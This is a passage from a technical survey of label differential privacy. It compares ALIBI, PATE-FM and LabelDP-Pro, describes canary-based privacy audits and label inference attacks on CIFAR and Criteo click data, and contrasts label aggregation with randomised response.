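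The score s_c is −1 if the noisy value for class c is 0 or less, 1 if it is 1 or more, and between −1 and 1 otherwise. The resulting probabilities form a soft label, and the network takes a training step towards it. When the same record comes up again, ALIBI repeats the calculation with the same noisy vector and the model's newer prediction.

Here is an example with three classes and ε = 2:

| Class | Noisy value | Soft label from an even prior | Model's later prediction | Soft label from that prediction |
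|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.4 | 21% | 80% | 61% |
| Dog | 1.3 | 70% | 15% | 38% |
| Frog | −0.6 | 9% | 5% | 2% |

At first the noisy vector favours "dog". Once the model has learned from other pictures what cats look like, the same vector gives a soft label that favours "cat".

Repeating these estimates causes no further privacy loss because ALIBI never uses the true label again after adding noise to it once. It then uses only the noisy vectors, the public features and models computed from them, so all later steps are post-processing. Multi-stage training uses its prior to decide how to randomise a label, so it needs a good prior before it randomises that label. ALIBI can start with a useless prior and still benefit from better ones later. Like randomised response, it needs no trusted curator.

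The update has a statistical flaw. Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't already include the evidence, but after the first pass the model has already trained on the same noisy vector, so ALIBI counts it more than once. This may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't affect the privacy guarantee.

On CIFAR-100, Malek and colleagues report 55.0% accuracy for ALIBI at ε = 3, against 28.7% for two-stage training. The lead shrinks as ε grows, and at ε = 8 both methods reach about 74%. It also depends on the set-up, since two-stage training reached 60.9% and ALIBI 51.3% in a later comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small network and ε = 1.

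### PATE-FM: teachers that share only their votes

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Papernot and co-workers introduced in 2017, was designed for full DP. It splits a private dataset into disjoint parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part. It then trains a final model, the student, on unlabelled public examples and releases only the student. For each public example, PATE counts how many teachers predict each class, adds noise to these counts and gives the student the class with the highest noisy count.

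Finding public data that resembles the private data is usually the hard part. Malek and colleagues observed that label DP avoids this problem, because the private dataset without its labels is already public.

Their version, PATE-FM, also uses the features to train better teachers. With n records and T teachers, each teacher gets the labels of only n/T records but the features of all n. It trains on both with FixMatch, a method for data with few labels. FixMatch slightly distorts an unlabelled image and uses the partly trained model to predict its label. If the model gives one label a high enough probability, FixMatch uses that label to train the model on a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The student also trains with FixMatch.

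To label a training image for the student, PATE-FM proceeds as follows:

1. Count the teachers' votes for each class.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the highest count. If the result is below a threshold, discard the image.
3. Otherwise, add fresh noise to every count and give the student the class that comes out on top.

Only one teacher trains on Alice's label, so changing it can change at most one vote on each image. The noise masks a change of that size, and composition adds up the privacy loss over all the images.

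In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 200 teachers had 250 labels each, and the noise in the last step had a standard deviation of 20 votes. The ensemble labelled 500 images for the student with 90.8% accuracy, and the student reached 93.7% at ε = 1.6. With 800 teachers and a standard deviation of 500 votes, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 36.4%, but a student with 250 such labels still reached 73.4% at ε = 0.18. FixMatch gets most of its information from the unlabelled images, so it can train a fairly accurate student with a few inaccurate labels.

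CIFAR-100 is much harder for this method because it has only 500 training images per class. With 200 teachers, each would have two or three labels per class. To reach about 70% accuracy, Malek and colleagues used just 20 teachers, each with about 25 labels per class. With so few votes, the noise had to be small, so its standard deviation was only two votes. The low noise and the 9,400 answers the student needed led to a bound of ε = 715, which is too large to guarantee any privacy in practice.

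Even that figure relies on a finer analysis of PATE-FM, which counts less privacy loss for an answer when most teachers agree, since one vote could hardly have changed it. The standard worst-case calculation for the same noise and number of answers gives an ε above 2,000. The size of the reduction depends on the private labels, so ε itself can leak information unless its publisher adds noise to it too.

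PATE-FM used 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computing time as ALIBI, because it has to train every teacher and models trained with few labels take longer to converge. It also needs someone to hold the true labels. FixMatch depends on distorting an image without changing what it shows, and there is no obvious way to do the same with a row of advertising data.

### LabelDP-Pro: removing noise from gradients

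When the features are public, each record can produce only K different gradients at any step, one for each possible label. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *LabelDP-Pro* to remove noise from DP-SGD.

For a batch of n records and K classes, anyone who knows the features can compute all nK possible per-record gradients. The batch's true gradient combines n of these vectors, so it lies in the subspace they span, while the noise spreads across all d dimensions of the parameter space. LabelDP-Pro projects the noisy gradient onto this subspace, moving it to the nearest point there. This leaves the true gradient unchanged and removes all noise perpendicular to the subspace. On average, the squared length of the noise falls from d to at most nK, in units of its variance per coordinate. With ten million parameters, a batch of 1,000 and ten classes, that is a reduction of at least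 99.9%.

Ignoring clipping, the true gradient is also an average of the known vectors, so it lies in their convex hull, which is only a small region of the subspace. Projecting onto the hull removes still more noise. The projection does not use the private labels, so it is post-processing and preserves the label DP guarantee. Because it uses the true features, the guarantee no longer covers them.

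DP-SGD draws its batches at random and keeps them secret. Alice's label cannot affect a step that leaves out her record, and uncertainty about which steps include it allows a smaller ε for the same noise. If the hull comes from the features of the same batch, the projected gradient may reveal who was in it, and this reduction in ε is lost. LabelDP-Pro therefore builds the hull from a second, independent batch. The true gradient may then lie slightly outside the hull, which introduces a small error, but the benefit of the smaller ε is much larger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 91.1% with a separate batch and 65.9% with the same one.

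The table compares LabelDP-Pro with DP-SGD and with the best of four methods that add noise to the labels: two forms of randomised response, two-stage training and ALIBI.

| ε | MNIST: best noisy-label method | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro | CIFAR-10: best noisy-label method | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 10.0% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.9% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 17.9% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
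| 0.5 | 82.5% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 35.8% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| 1.0 | 94.1% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| 2.0 | 96.8% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 51.4% | 52.0% |

At ε = 0.1 the noisy-label methods do no better than guessing among ten classes. Most of LabelDP-Pro's lead over them comes from DP-SGD, which beats them at small ε even though it also protects the features. DP-SGD has the advantage of a trusted curator, which the noisy-label methods lack. At larger ε the noisy-label methods do better, because the share of wrong labels under randomised response falls exponentially as ε grows, while the noise in DP-SGD shrinks only about in proportion to 1/ε. In a test that varied the number of classes, plain randomised response overtook LabelDP-Pro at an ε between 1.0 and 1.3.

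The projection alone does not explain LabelDP-Pro's improvement over DP-SGD. Noise sometimes causes the projection to put nearly all its weight on a wrong class, which makes training unstable. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues fix this by mixing in equal weights for all the known gradients. On MNIST at ε = 0.5, this smoothing raised accuracy from 88.2%, which was below the 90.9% of plain DP-SGD, to 94.1%.

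Public features can help more directly if they are used to train an encoder without labels. With such an encoder, LabelDP-Pro reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 and 86.6% at ε = 0.18. DP-SGD with the same encoder was close behind, at 71.8% and 86.4%. PATE-FM had 73.4% at ε = 0.18, but at ε = 1.6 it was ahead of LabelDP-Pro, with 93.7% against 87.7%.

The projection made a larger difference on advertising data. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues used a 30-day sample of traffic from the advertising company Criteo to predict whether a click led to a sale, and applied the guarantee to all of a user's impressions together. Randomised response must then divide ε among the user's labels, while DP-SGD and LabelDP-Pro can clip the user's combined gradient. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sale above a random non-sale (0.5 for guessing). With five impressions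 per user and ε = 1, AUC was 0.638 for randomised response, 0.722 for DP-SGD and 0.777 for LabelDP-Pro, compared with 0.824 without privacy.

Finding the projection takes about 200 small optimisation steps for each training step. In the experiments, this made an epoch 1.1 to 3.8 times as long as with DP-SGD. The extra computation is modest compared with what PATE-FM requires.

### Planting wrong labels to measure leakage

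The proven ε may be much larger than the actual privacy loss, so Malek and colleagues also attacked their models to see how much the models had memorised.

They chose 1,000 training images and gave each a random wrong label. Such planted examples are called canaries. Suppose a picture of a frog was labelled "truck". The attacker sees the picture and two labels, "truck" and another random wrong one, say "ship", and has to guess which was in the training data. The attacker picks the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, but may abstain if both probabilities are low. Since both labels are wrong, general knowledge about frogs doesn't help. An attacker without the model would be right half the time, so any advantage over that must come from memorisation.

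The conversion to ε follows from the definition of differential privacy. The dataset with "truck" and the dataset with "ship" are neighbours under label DP. The attacker's guess depends only on the model, so the probability of guessing "truck" when it is correct is at most e^ε times the probability of guessing "truck" when it is wrong. The same holds for "ship". Adding the two inequalities shows that correct guesses are at most e^ε times as likely as wrong ones. If α is the share of correct guesses among those the attacker makes, then α/(1 − α) ≤ e^ε, or

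ε ≥ log(α / (1 − α)).

The paper proves this formula in its appendix. The main text has 1 − log(α/(1 − α)), which must be a misprint, because it would give ε ≥ 1 for an attacker who tosses a coin and a lower value for one who guesses well.

Planting one canary at a time would require training about 1,000 models. Malek and colleagues planted all 1,000 in one model and treated the guesses as independent, which they called a heuristic. As a check, they trained ten ALIBI models with 100 canaries each and got similar results. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski later gave this kind of test a theoretical basis in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023). They proved that when independent coin tosses decide what goes into the training data, the number of correct guesses is limited in much the same way as if each guess came from a separate run.

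The table shows the results for pairs of models with similar accuracy. The measured values are 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Accuracy (PATE-FM / ALIBI) | PATE-FM: proven ε | Measured | ALIBI: proven ε | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% / 94.0% | 1.6 | 0.0–0.9 | 8.0 | 2.9–4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% / 84.2% | 0.29 | 0.0–0.6 | 2.1 | 1.0–2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.4% / 71.0% | 0.18 | 0.0–0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0–2.2 |
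| CIFAR-100 | 69.9% / 71.4% | 715 | 0.4–1.0 | 6.3 | 2.8–3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.0% / 51.6% | 16 | 0.2–0.7 | 3.0 | 1.4–2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.5% / 31.4% | 7.9 | 0.2–0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6–1.0 |

Only the lower end of each interval is evidence about the true ε. The upper end reflects uncertainty about how well this attack works, so it can exceed the proven value without contradicting the proof.

On CIFAR-10, PATE-FM is more private than ALIBI by both the proven ε and the ε measured by the attack. On CIFAR-100, the two measures rank the methods differently. At about 70% accuracy, PATE-FM's proven ε is more than 100 times ALIBI's, but its measured ε is much lower than ALIBI's. The attacker guessed correctly about 94% to 97% of the time against ALIBI and 60% to 73% against PATE-FM.

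### What the gap between proof and measurement means

Low leakage is plausible for PATE-FM because a canary's wrong label reaches only one of the 20 teachers. Even if that teacher memorises the label, the other 19 will usually outvote it. The proof must also cover much worse cases, such as when an attacker knows how all the other teachers voted on an image and the vote was nearly tied.

Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, also confirmed that the standard proof for PATE is loose, because the exact privacy loss they calculated for given vote counts was lower than the usual bound. In their attacks, PATE leaked very little when it answered questions about ordinary test images, but considerably more when the attacker could ask about the same image repeatedly. PATE-FM draws its questions at random from the training images, so the first case is the one that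 applies. However, their ensembles had at least 200 teachers, and a single vote carries more weight in an ensemble of 20.

A loose proof can also distort comparisons between similar methods. Malek and colleagues tried a version of ALIBI with Gaussian noise. At about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, its proven ε was 17, compared with 6.3 for the Laplace version, but both leaked almost the same amount under the attack.

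The attack may also be weak, because it looks only at the finished model's predictions and ignores how the model was trained. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that tests with many canaries in a single run can miss even a total failure of privacy. In one example, an algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all but one of the entries can work out the remaining one with certainty, so no finite ε holds. But a tester who has randomised all the entries at once learns nothing about any single entry.

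This problem, which they call interference, arises when an output mixes many people's data. PATE-FM mixes data when it trains its teachers and again when it counts their votes. ALIBI adds noise to each label separately. Randomised response does the same, and the test can recover its true ε if the tester sees the noisy labels. The test may therefore underestimate PATE-FM's leakage more than ALIBI's, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

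*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* used an audit that plants no labels to compare the two methods on CIFAR-10 at the same proven ε, and found no privacy advantage for PATE-FM. At ε = 1, the audit measured 0.79 for PATE-FM and 0.67 for ALIBI. This is compatible with the earlier results, because PATE-FM can leak as much as ALIBI at a given ε and still be more accurate. But it doesn't support the idea that PATE-FM is generally more private than its proof suggests.

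Malek and colleagues themselves call measured bounds "provisional and conditional", since a better attack or more computing power can overturn them. Neither can overturn a proven bound, so anyone who needs a guarantee at 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 has to choose ALIBI over PATE-FM, even if PATE-FM leaks less. But ALIBI's guarantee is also weak. At ε = 6.3, an attacker who starts out thinking a label has a 1% chance of being correct could become 85% sure of it. The choice is less pressing now because newer training methods for noisy labels, such as XMix, reach higher accuracy with plain randomised response at a smaller ε.

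## Guessing private labels from public features: the Criteo click data

Anyone who has the features of the training records can run the trained model on them and use its predictions as guesses at the private labels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, call this the simple prediction attack. It is the most basic label inference attack, and its accuracy equals the model's accuracy on its training data. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier trained with label DP at ε = 0.1, it guessed 86.9% of the training labels correctly. This seems to contradict the label DP guarantee, which at ε = 0.1 lets a model change the odds on any one label by a factor of at most 1.11.

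Very little of that accuracy came from the private labels. The classifier used RRWithPrior, with a prior from a model trained on outside data. With plain randomised response at the same ε, the attack got only 15.8% right. The classifier with the prior was also correct on 87.6% of the test images, whose labels were not used in its training, so the attack did no better on the training images than on new ones.

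Wu and colleagues also cite a case closer to advertising, in which two companies train a network together. One company holds the features and computes the first layers, while the other holds the labels and computes the rest. Label DP protects the gradients that pass between them. Sun and colleagues found in 2022 that with ε = 0.5, the company with the features could still predict the labels with an AUC of 0.75.

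### The case against label DP

*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, a 2021 workshop paper by Busa-Fekete, Syed and others, argues that the guarantee is significantly weaker than it appears, because an attacker can "un-noise" the labels. Bayes' rule shows how this works for a yes-or-no label. An attacker who sees the features x and the noisy label ỹ can calculate

odds of "yes" = (odds from the base rate) × Pr[x | yes] / Pr[x | no] × Pr[ỹ | yes] / Pr[ỹ | no].

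Label DP keeps the last factor, which comes from the noisy label, between e^−ε and e^ε, but it doesn't limit the factor before it, which comes from the features. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have an illness and that one patient's X-ray raises the probability to 95%. The X-ray has multiplied the odds by 171, or about e^5.1. A noisy label with ε = 1 can multiply them by at most a further 2.7.

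The paper relates the privacy loss to the Jeffreys divergence between the features of "yes" records and those of "no" records. This divergence is the average logarithm of the features' factor among "yes" records, minus the same average among "no" records. If it is large, the features separate the two groups well, so an accurate classifier exists and an attacker can use it. If it is zero, the features help neither the attacker nor the model. The paper concludes that there is "no free lunch", meaning that label DP protects labels strongly only where no good classifier exists. It recommends considering this trade-off when choosing which features to make public.

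A later paper, *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023), questions whether the attacker has the features. Its example is a hypothetical hospital that runs a machine learning competition to diagnose a sensitive illness from X-rays. Neither the diagnoses nor the X-rays are public beforehand, so entrants get both from the hospital. The X-rays themselves are not sensitive, but patients are unlikely to accept a release that lets strangers work out who is ill.

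The paper's alternative, label DP with conditional features, changes which datasets count as neighbours. Under ordinary label DP, Alice's label changes from "ill" to "healthy" while her X-ray stays the same. Under the new definition, a healthy Alice also gets a healthy person's X-ray, drawn at random from the X-rays that healthy people have. The release must look similar whether Alice is ill or healthy, so whatever the X-ray reveals about the illness now counts towards the privacy loss. The paper proves that as this guarantee becomes stronger, the accuracy of an attacker who sees only the release falls towards that of always guessing the most common label.

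Methods that randomise the labels but publish the features unchanged can fail this definition for every finite ε. If all ill patients and no healthy patients have a shadow on their X-rays, the X-ray reveals the diagnosis however noisy the label is. The effect can be much smaller on advertising data. The paper considered randomised response with an ordinary ε of about 5.2 on a set of ad records from Criteo, the company whose sales data was used to test LabelDP-Pro. It estimated that the privacy loss, counting the features, exceeded 6 for only about 5% of users.

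To satisfy the new definition, the paper recommends randomising the features as well:

1. Keep the true label with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise, replace it with one of the K labels at random.
2. Separately, keep the true features with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise, pick a label at random and have a generative model produce realistic features for it.

This method has a proven ε of 2 log(1 + (1 − λ)K/λ) + Δ, where Δ measures how far the synthetic features are from the real ones. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the attack's accuracy fell below 65% at λ = 0.4, while a model trained on the released data still classified more than 95% of new digits correctly.

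The formula gives an ε of at least 5.5 for that setting, even with a perfect generator. About 60% of the released images are still the originals, and a good classifier can correctly classify nearly all of them. The generator was also trained on the digits it was supposed to protect, and the formula does not count what the generator might reveal. The paper suggests generators trained on public data as an alternative.

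A bigger limitation is that the method only works if the attacker lacks the original features. Someone who already has Alice's real X-ray can run the finished classifier on it. An ad network can do the same because it holds the real features of every impression.

### Limiting the attacker's advantage instead

In a reply to the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues agree that label DP can't limit an attacker's accuracy, and prove this for every ε above zero. Suppose there are two kinds of users, 5,000 of each, and everyone of the first kind clicks on an ad while nobody of the second kind does. Randomised response with ε = 0.1 leaves only 52.5% of the labels intact. But a model that takes a majority vote within each group will almost certainly learn the right answer for both, and an attacker can then use it to recover every label. With more users, the attacker's expected accuracy approaches 100%. Full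 DP can't prevent this either, since any model that predicts well on new data will also predict well on its training data.

They therefore measure the attacker's advantage. The baseline is an attacker who knows exactly how likely each label is for any given features, and always guesses the likeliest one, without seeing the model. For any attack on a model with (ε, δ)-label DP, they prove that

advantage ≤ 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

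The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which an arbitrary value replaces Alice's label before training and everyone else's labels stay the same. The imaginary run's model contains nothing about her true label, so no attacker can beat the baseline. The two datasets are neighbours, so differential privacy limits how much the attacker's chance of success can rise when the model is trained on her true label instead.

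To see by how much, take δ = 0 and let p be the probability of some event with her true label and q its probability with the replacement. Label DP requires p ≤ e^ε q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The gap p − q is widest when both hold with equality, which happens at p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and q = 1/(1 + e^ε), so the gap is at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε). Averaging over the records and over everyone else's labels extends this bound to the whole dataset.

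This argument removes only Alice's own label, so it fails if other records reveal her label. Wu and colleagues assume that each label is independent of all other records, but advertising data can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a user likes a brand, the features do not reveal the outcome, and the user's hundred impressions all get the same label as a result. With ε = 0.5 for each impression, the cap on the advantage is 0.24. But a majority vote over the hundred noisy labels is right about 99% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.49 over a coin toss.

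Where the assumption holds, the cap is often much higher than the actual advantage. With two classes, the baseline attacker is right at least half the time, so the advantage cannot exceed 0.5. The cap is above 0.5 once ε exceeds 1.1, so it then adds no further limit. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the cap was close to the measured advantage for 100 classes at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, but could be well above it for two classes.

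*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact advantage for randomised response with two labels. Its measure is a version of the one Wu and colleagues had proposed in reply to the original critics, two of whom co-wrote this paper. If the rarer label has probability r given the features, and the noise flips a label with probability π = 1/(1 + e^ε), the advantage is r − π, or zero if r is below π. No method with the same ε and δ = 0 can reveal more about a single yes-or-no label than randomised response, so under the independence assumption this value is an upper limit for all of them.

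| ε | General cap | Two equally likely labels | 3% chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

On one of their datasets, they estimated the average advantage at ε = 1 as 0.00095.

An attacker can learn about a user's label even when the advantage is zero. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of having clicked, and the noisy label with ε = 3 is "click". The attacker's estimate of that chance rises to 38%. The best guess is still "no click", so the advantage is zero, but the user may care about the change. The 2024 paper therefore also measures the change in the log-odds, which label DP limits to ε for every record.

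### The test on Criteo's click logs

CIFAR-10 is an easy target for the simple prediction attack because an image nearly determines its label. Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the real use of label DP, using the Criteo 1TB Click Logs, which contain more than four billion records from 24 days. Each record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, whose meaning Criteo does not disclose, and a label for whether the user clicked on the ad. About 97% of the records have no click. The researchers sampled one million records from the first day and trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard type of model for tabular data, on 80% of them.

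The metric is log loss, the average of −log(the probability the model gave to what happened), so lower is better. Predicting a 3% chance of a click for every impression scores 0.135. Trees trained without privacy scored 0.123, so even then the features helped only a little.

| ε | Randomised response | Same noisy click rate for everyone | Randomised response with noise correction | PATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
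| No privacy | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.151 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.676 |

None of the label DP methods beat the constant prediction at ε = 2 or below. Two-stage training didn't either; it scored 0.346 at ε = 1.

The third column, which is a calculation and not part of the experiment, suggests why plain randomised response did so badly. At ε = 2 it flips 12% of the labels. Since almost all the true labels are "no click", this creates many false clicks, so about 14% of the noisy labels are "click". A model that ignored the features and predicted 14% for everyone would score 0.207, almost the same as the trees. The match is even closer at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1.

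Most of the extra loss, then, comes from the trees learning the wrong click rate, which an analyst could correct with the equation from Warner's survey. The noise correction that Wu and colleagues tried reduced the log loss considerably at ε = 1 and ε = 2, but it stayed above 0.135. Log loss alone doesn't show whether the trees could still rank impressions usefully. Ranking can remain useful with this much noise, as it partly did for randomised response on Criteo's sales data.

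*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* repeated the set-up with new models and found a similar pattern. With noise correction, log loss was 0.156 at ε = 2 and 0.171 at ε = 1, compared with 0.130 without privacy.

RRWithPrior, the algorithm of Ghazi and colleagues, produced no usable model at ε = 2 or below because it replaced every training label with "no click". For an impression with a 3% chance of a click, its output depends on the true label only if ε exceeds about 3.5, because below that a constant "no click" is right more often than a randomised answer. Wu and colleagues used different priors for different impressions by grouping those with similar features into 100 clusters. But at ε = 2 the algorithm uses a cluster's labels only if the cluster's estimated click rate is above 12%, and evidently no cluster had a rate that high.

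The imbalance also makes raw attack accuracy meaningless, because an attacker who always guesses "no click" is right 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore weighted a correctly guessed click about 32 times as heavily as a correctly guessed non-click. On this scale, a perfect attacker scores 1, and one who always gives the same answer scores 0.5. They estimated the best possible score without the private labels at 0.676, the highest any of their models reached on test data. The simple prediction attack scored slightly above this at ε = 8 and below it at ε = 2, though it still guessed about 97% of the labels correctly.

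A negative advantage here is weak evidence of privacy, because the attack relied on models that had become poor. An ad network that receives noisy labels from an advertiser can do better by guessing that each noisy label is the true one. On the weighted scale, this scores e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.88 at ε = 2. Subtracting 0.676 gives advantages of about 0.05 and 0.20, still well below the caps of 0.46 and 0.76.

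The audit in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* was better at detecting memorised labels. For each of 200,000 records, a coin toss decided whether the attacker saw the true training label or a substitute drawn from the predictions of a model trained on another day's data. The attacker then had to guess which of the two it had seen. If the substitutes are realistic, knowing the general pattern of clicks doesn't help, so only memorisation can raise the attacker's success rate above 50%. The audit overstates the leakage if the substitutes are unrealistic.

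For randomised response, it measured a privacy loss of 1.29 at ε = 8, where the simple prediction attack had found almost no advantage, and 0.34 at ε = 1. Without privacy protection, the loss was only 1.37. *BLIA* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also measures memorisation in models with two labels, but by flipping half the labels in chosen parts of the training data.

### When full DP protects labels better

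The baseline is lower if the attacker does not have the features. Without the image, the best guess at a CIFAR-10 label is right 10% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the records are independent, full DP limits the attacker's advantage over this baseline by the same formula as before. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who sees only the model can therefore be right at most 15% of the time.

Label DP gives no such limit, because it allows the model to reveal its training features. An attacker who extracts an image from the model can use the same model to classify it, and may infer the correct label more than 80% of the time. Full DP is therefore the better choice for a hospital that wants to publish a diagnostic model but keep its X-rays private, even if it considers only the diagnoses sensitive. Full DP loses this advantage if the attacker gets the X-rays from another source.

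The hospital in the competition example wants to share the records themselves, so full DP would require heavy noise on each X-ray as well as each diagnosis. Label DP with conditional features is an attempt to use less noise. Sekiguchi, Takagi and colleagues, in *Label Differential Privacy can Release Unexpected Leakage*, prove that full DP in the local setting implies the conditional guarantee. In their experiments, label DP generally gave more accurate models than full DP for the same attack accuracy. Full DP did better in one case, where the features were strongly related to the labels and label DP had an ε of 0.1. That much noise on the labels made the model worse, and an attacker could still guess the labels from the features, which had no noise.

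### Whether an accurate guess is a breach

The two sides agree on how often an attacker guesses correctly but disagree about which part of that success to count as a loss of privacy. Wu and colleagues subtract what an attacker could infer from the features with perfect knowledge of the population. Sekiguchi and colleagues subtract what an attacker could infer from the noisy label alone, and call the rest "unexpected leakage". Their example is a dataset with blood pressure as a feature and hypertension as the label. Anyone who sees a high reading can diagnose hypertension, which counts as no leakage by the first measure and a great deal by the second.

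The dispute is therefore about whether an accurate inference from a pattern in the population is a breach of privacy. Wu and colleagues agree with *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that it is not. But their baseline can understate how much the model helps an attacker, because it assumes the attacker already knows the pattern perfectly, whereas a real attacker may learn it only from the model. Even then, adding noise to Alice's own label wouldn't prevent the inference, because the pattern comes from other people's clicks.

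The hospital's patients have a stronger complaint, even if inference isn't treated as a breach, because their X-rays were private until the hospital released them. If Alice had refused to take part, entrants would have had no X-ray of hers to classify, however much they learned about the illness from other patients. Her participation exposed her diagnosis, which is the kind of harm that differential privacy is meant to limit. Label DP doesn't limit that harm because it assumes the X-ray was already public. The assumption holds for an ad network that served the ads itself, but not for the hospital.

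## Averaging labels over groups compared with randomising them

An ad network can also hide individual labels by grouping records and publishing only the share of positive labels in each group, with no added noise. This method, called label aggregation, leaves the features of every record visible. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Apple's SKAN system, which tells ad companies about purchases only in aggregate over several impressions. Training a model on such averages is called learning from label proportions. Political campaigns faced the same task earlier, because individual votes are secret but district totals are public.

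An exact average of a group's labels does not satisfy label DP for any ε, even though nobody's label appears in the published table. In *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024), Busa-Fekete and colleagues measured how much averages and randomised labels each reveal, and how well a model can learn from each.

### How a model learns from averages

The usual training method is proportion matching. The model predicts a probability for every record in a group, and training adjusts the model until the average of these predictions is close to the group's published average. A model can match the averages and still be useless for predicting individual labels. If 3% of impressions lead to a click and the groups are large and random, every group's average is close to 3%, so a model that predicts 3% for every impression matches them all closely. To do better, the model has to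 learn from small differences between groups.

*Easy Learning from Label Proportions* offers an alternative that estimates the label of each record. If a group of k records contains S clicks and the overall click rate is p, the method in effect gives every record in the group the label

S − (k − 1)p.

The other k − 1 records contain (k − 1)p clicks on average. Subtracting this number from the group's total leaves the record's own label plus the random variation in the others. In a group of eight with two clicks, the estimate is 1.79 for each record, and in a group with none it is −0.21. Neither value is a possible label, but the estimates are right on average. The variation grows with the size of the group, and the paper proves that a learner needs about k times as much data as with individual labels.

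This variation in other people's labels is also the only thing that hides Alice's label from an attacker. Unlike noise from a random number generator, those labels may be known to somebody.

### Why an exact average gives no bound

In a group of eight impressions with a 3% click rate, the chance of no clicks is 0.97⁸, or 78%. The group's average is then zero, which reveals all eight labels. An average of zero is possible if Alice did not click and impossible if she did, so the ratio in the definition of label DP is infinite.

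A group with no clicks reveals everyone's label, but larger groups are less likely to have none. With 512 impressions, about one group in six million has no clicks. However, Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a modern system might create billions of groups. A billion groups of 512 would still include about 170 with no clicks.

Group size gives no protection against someone who knows the other labels. An attacker who knows seven of the labels in a group of eight can subtract them from the total to get the last one, and can do the same with 511 out of 512. In practice, a company could expose a user's label by publishing her group's total before and after she deletes her account, since the difference between the two totals is her label.

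Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues (2023) observe in *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation* that choosing the groups at random doesn't help either. Whatever the grouping, the totals add up to the number of clicks in the whole dataset, so anyone who knows every label except Alice's can work out hers.

Even an attacker who knows none of the labels can learn about a person's label by combining the group's average with the features. Suppose a group of eight contains exactly one click. Based on the features alone, Alice had a 20% chance of clicking and the other seven had 1% each. Bayes' rule divides the one click among them in proportion to their odds, which are 0.25 for Alice and about 0.01 for each of the others, so the chance that Alice clicked rises from 20% to 78%. Randomised response with ε = 1 could raise it to 40% at most.

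### Adding noise to the average

Changing one label changes the average of k labels by 1/k. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/(kε) to the average therefore gives label DP with privacy loss ε, even against an attacker who knows the other k − 1 labels. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) had already proposed Laplace noise for group counts, but it split the privacy budget among the groups. This is unnecessary when each record belongs to only one group.

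The average label of a larger group needs less noise, and *Learning from Label Proportions* (2023), which uses Gaussian noise on groups of 8 to 512, starts from the intuition that larger groups therefore offer better privacy. But the noise on the count of clicks is the same for every group size, so a larger group does not make the estimate of any single label more precise. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and a group of eight with a 3% click rate, that estimate has a variance of 2 from the noise and 0.2 from the other seven labels. Randomised response with the same ε has a noise variance of only 0.92 after correction for the known error rate.

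Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested whole-number noise drawn from a two-sided geometric distribution, clipping the noisy count to between 0 and k. For a group of one, this method is exactly randomised response, so the practical question is whether any larger group size improves on it.

Brahmbhatt and colleagues get a privacy guarantee without adding noise to the labels. Their mechanism gives every record a random weight from a normal distribution and publishes the weighted sums of the features and of the labels. It repeats this m times with fresh weights. The summed features can be used to predict part of the summed label, and the rest is random, with a variance equal to the squared error of the best linear model on the whole dataset. The guarantee therefore depends on a linear model predicting the labels badly enough, and the sums would offer no protection if it predicted them perfectly.

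The theorem also limits the number of sums. For a million impressions with a 3% click rate and ε = 1, it allows at most about 180. That may be enough for a linear model with few features, the case the paper analyses, but it is very few for a neural network.

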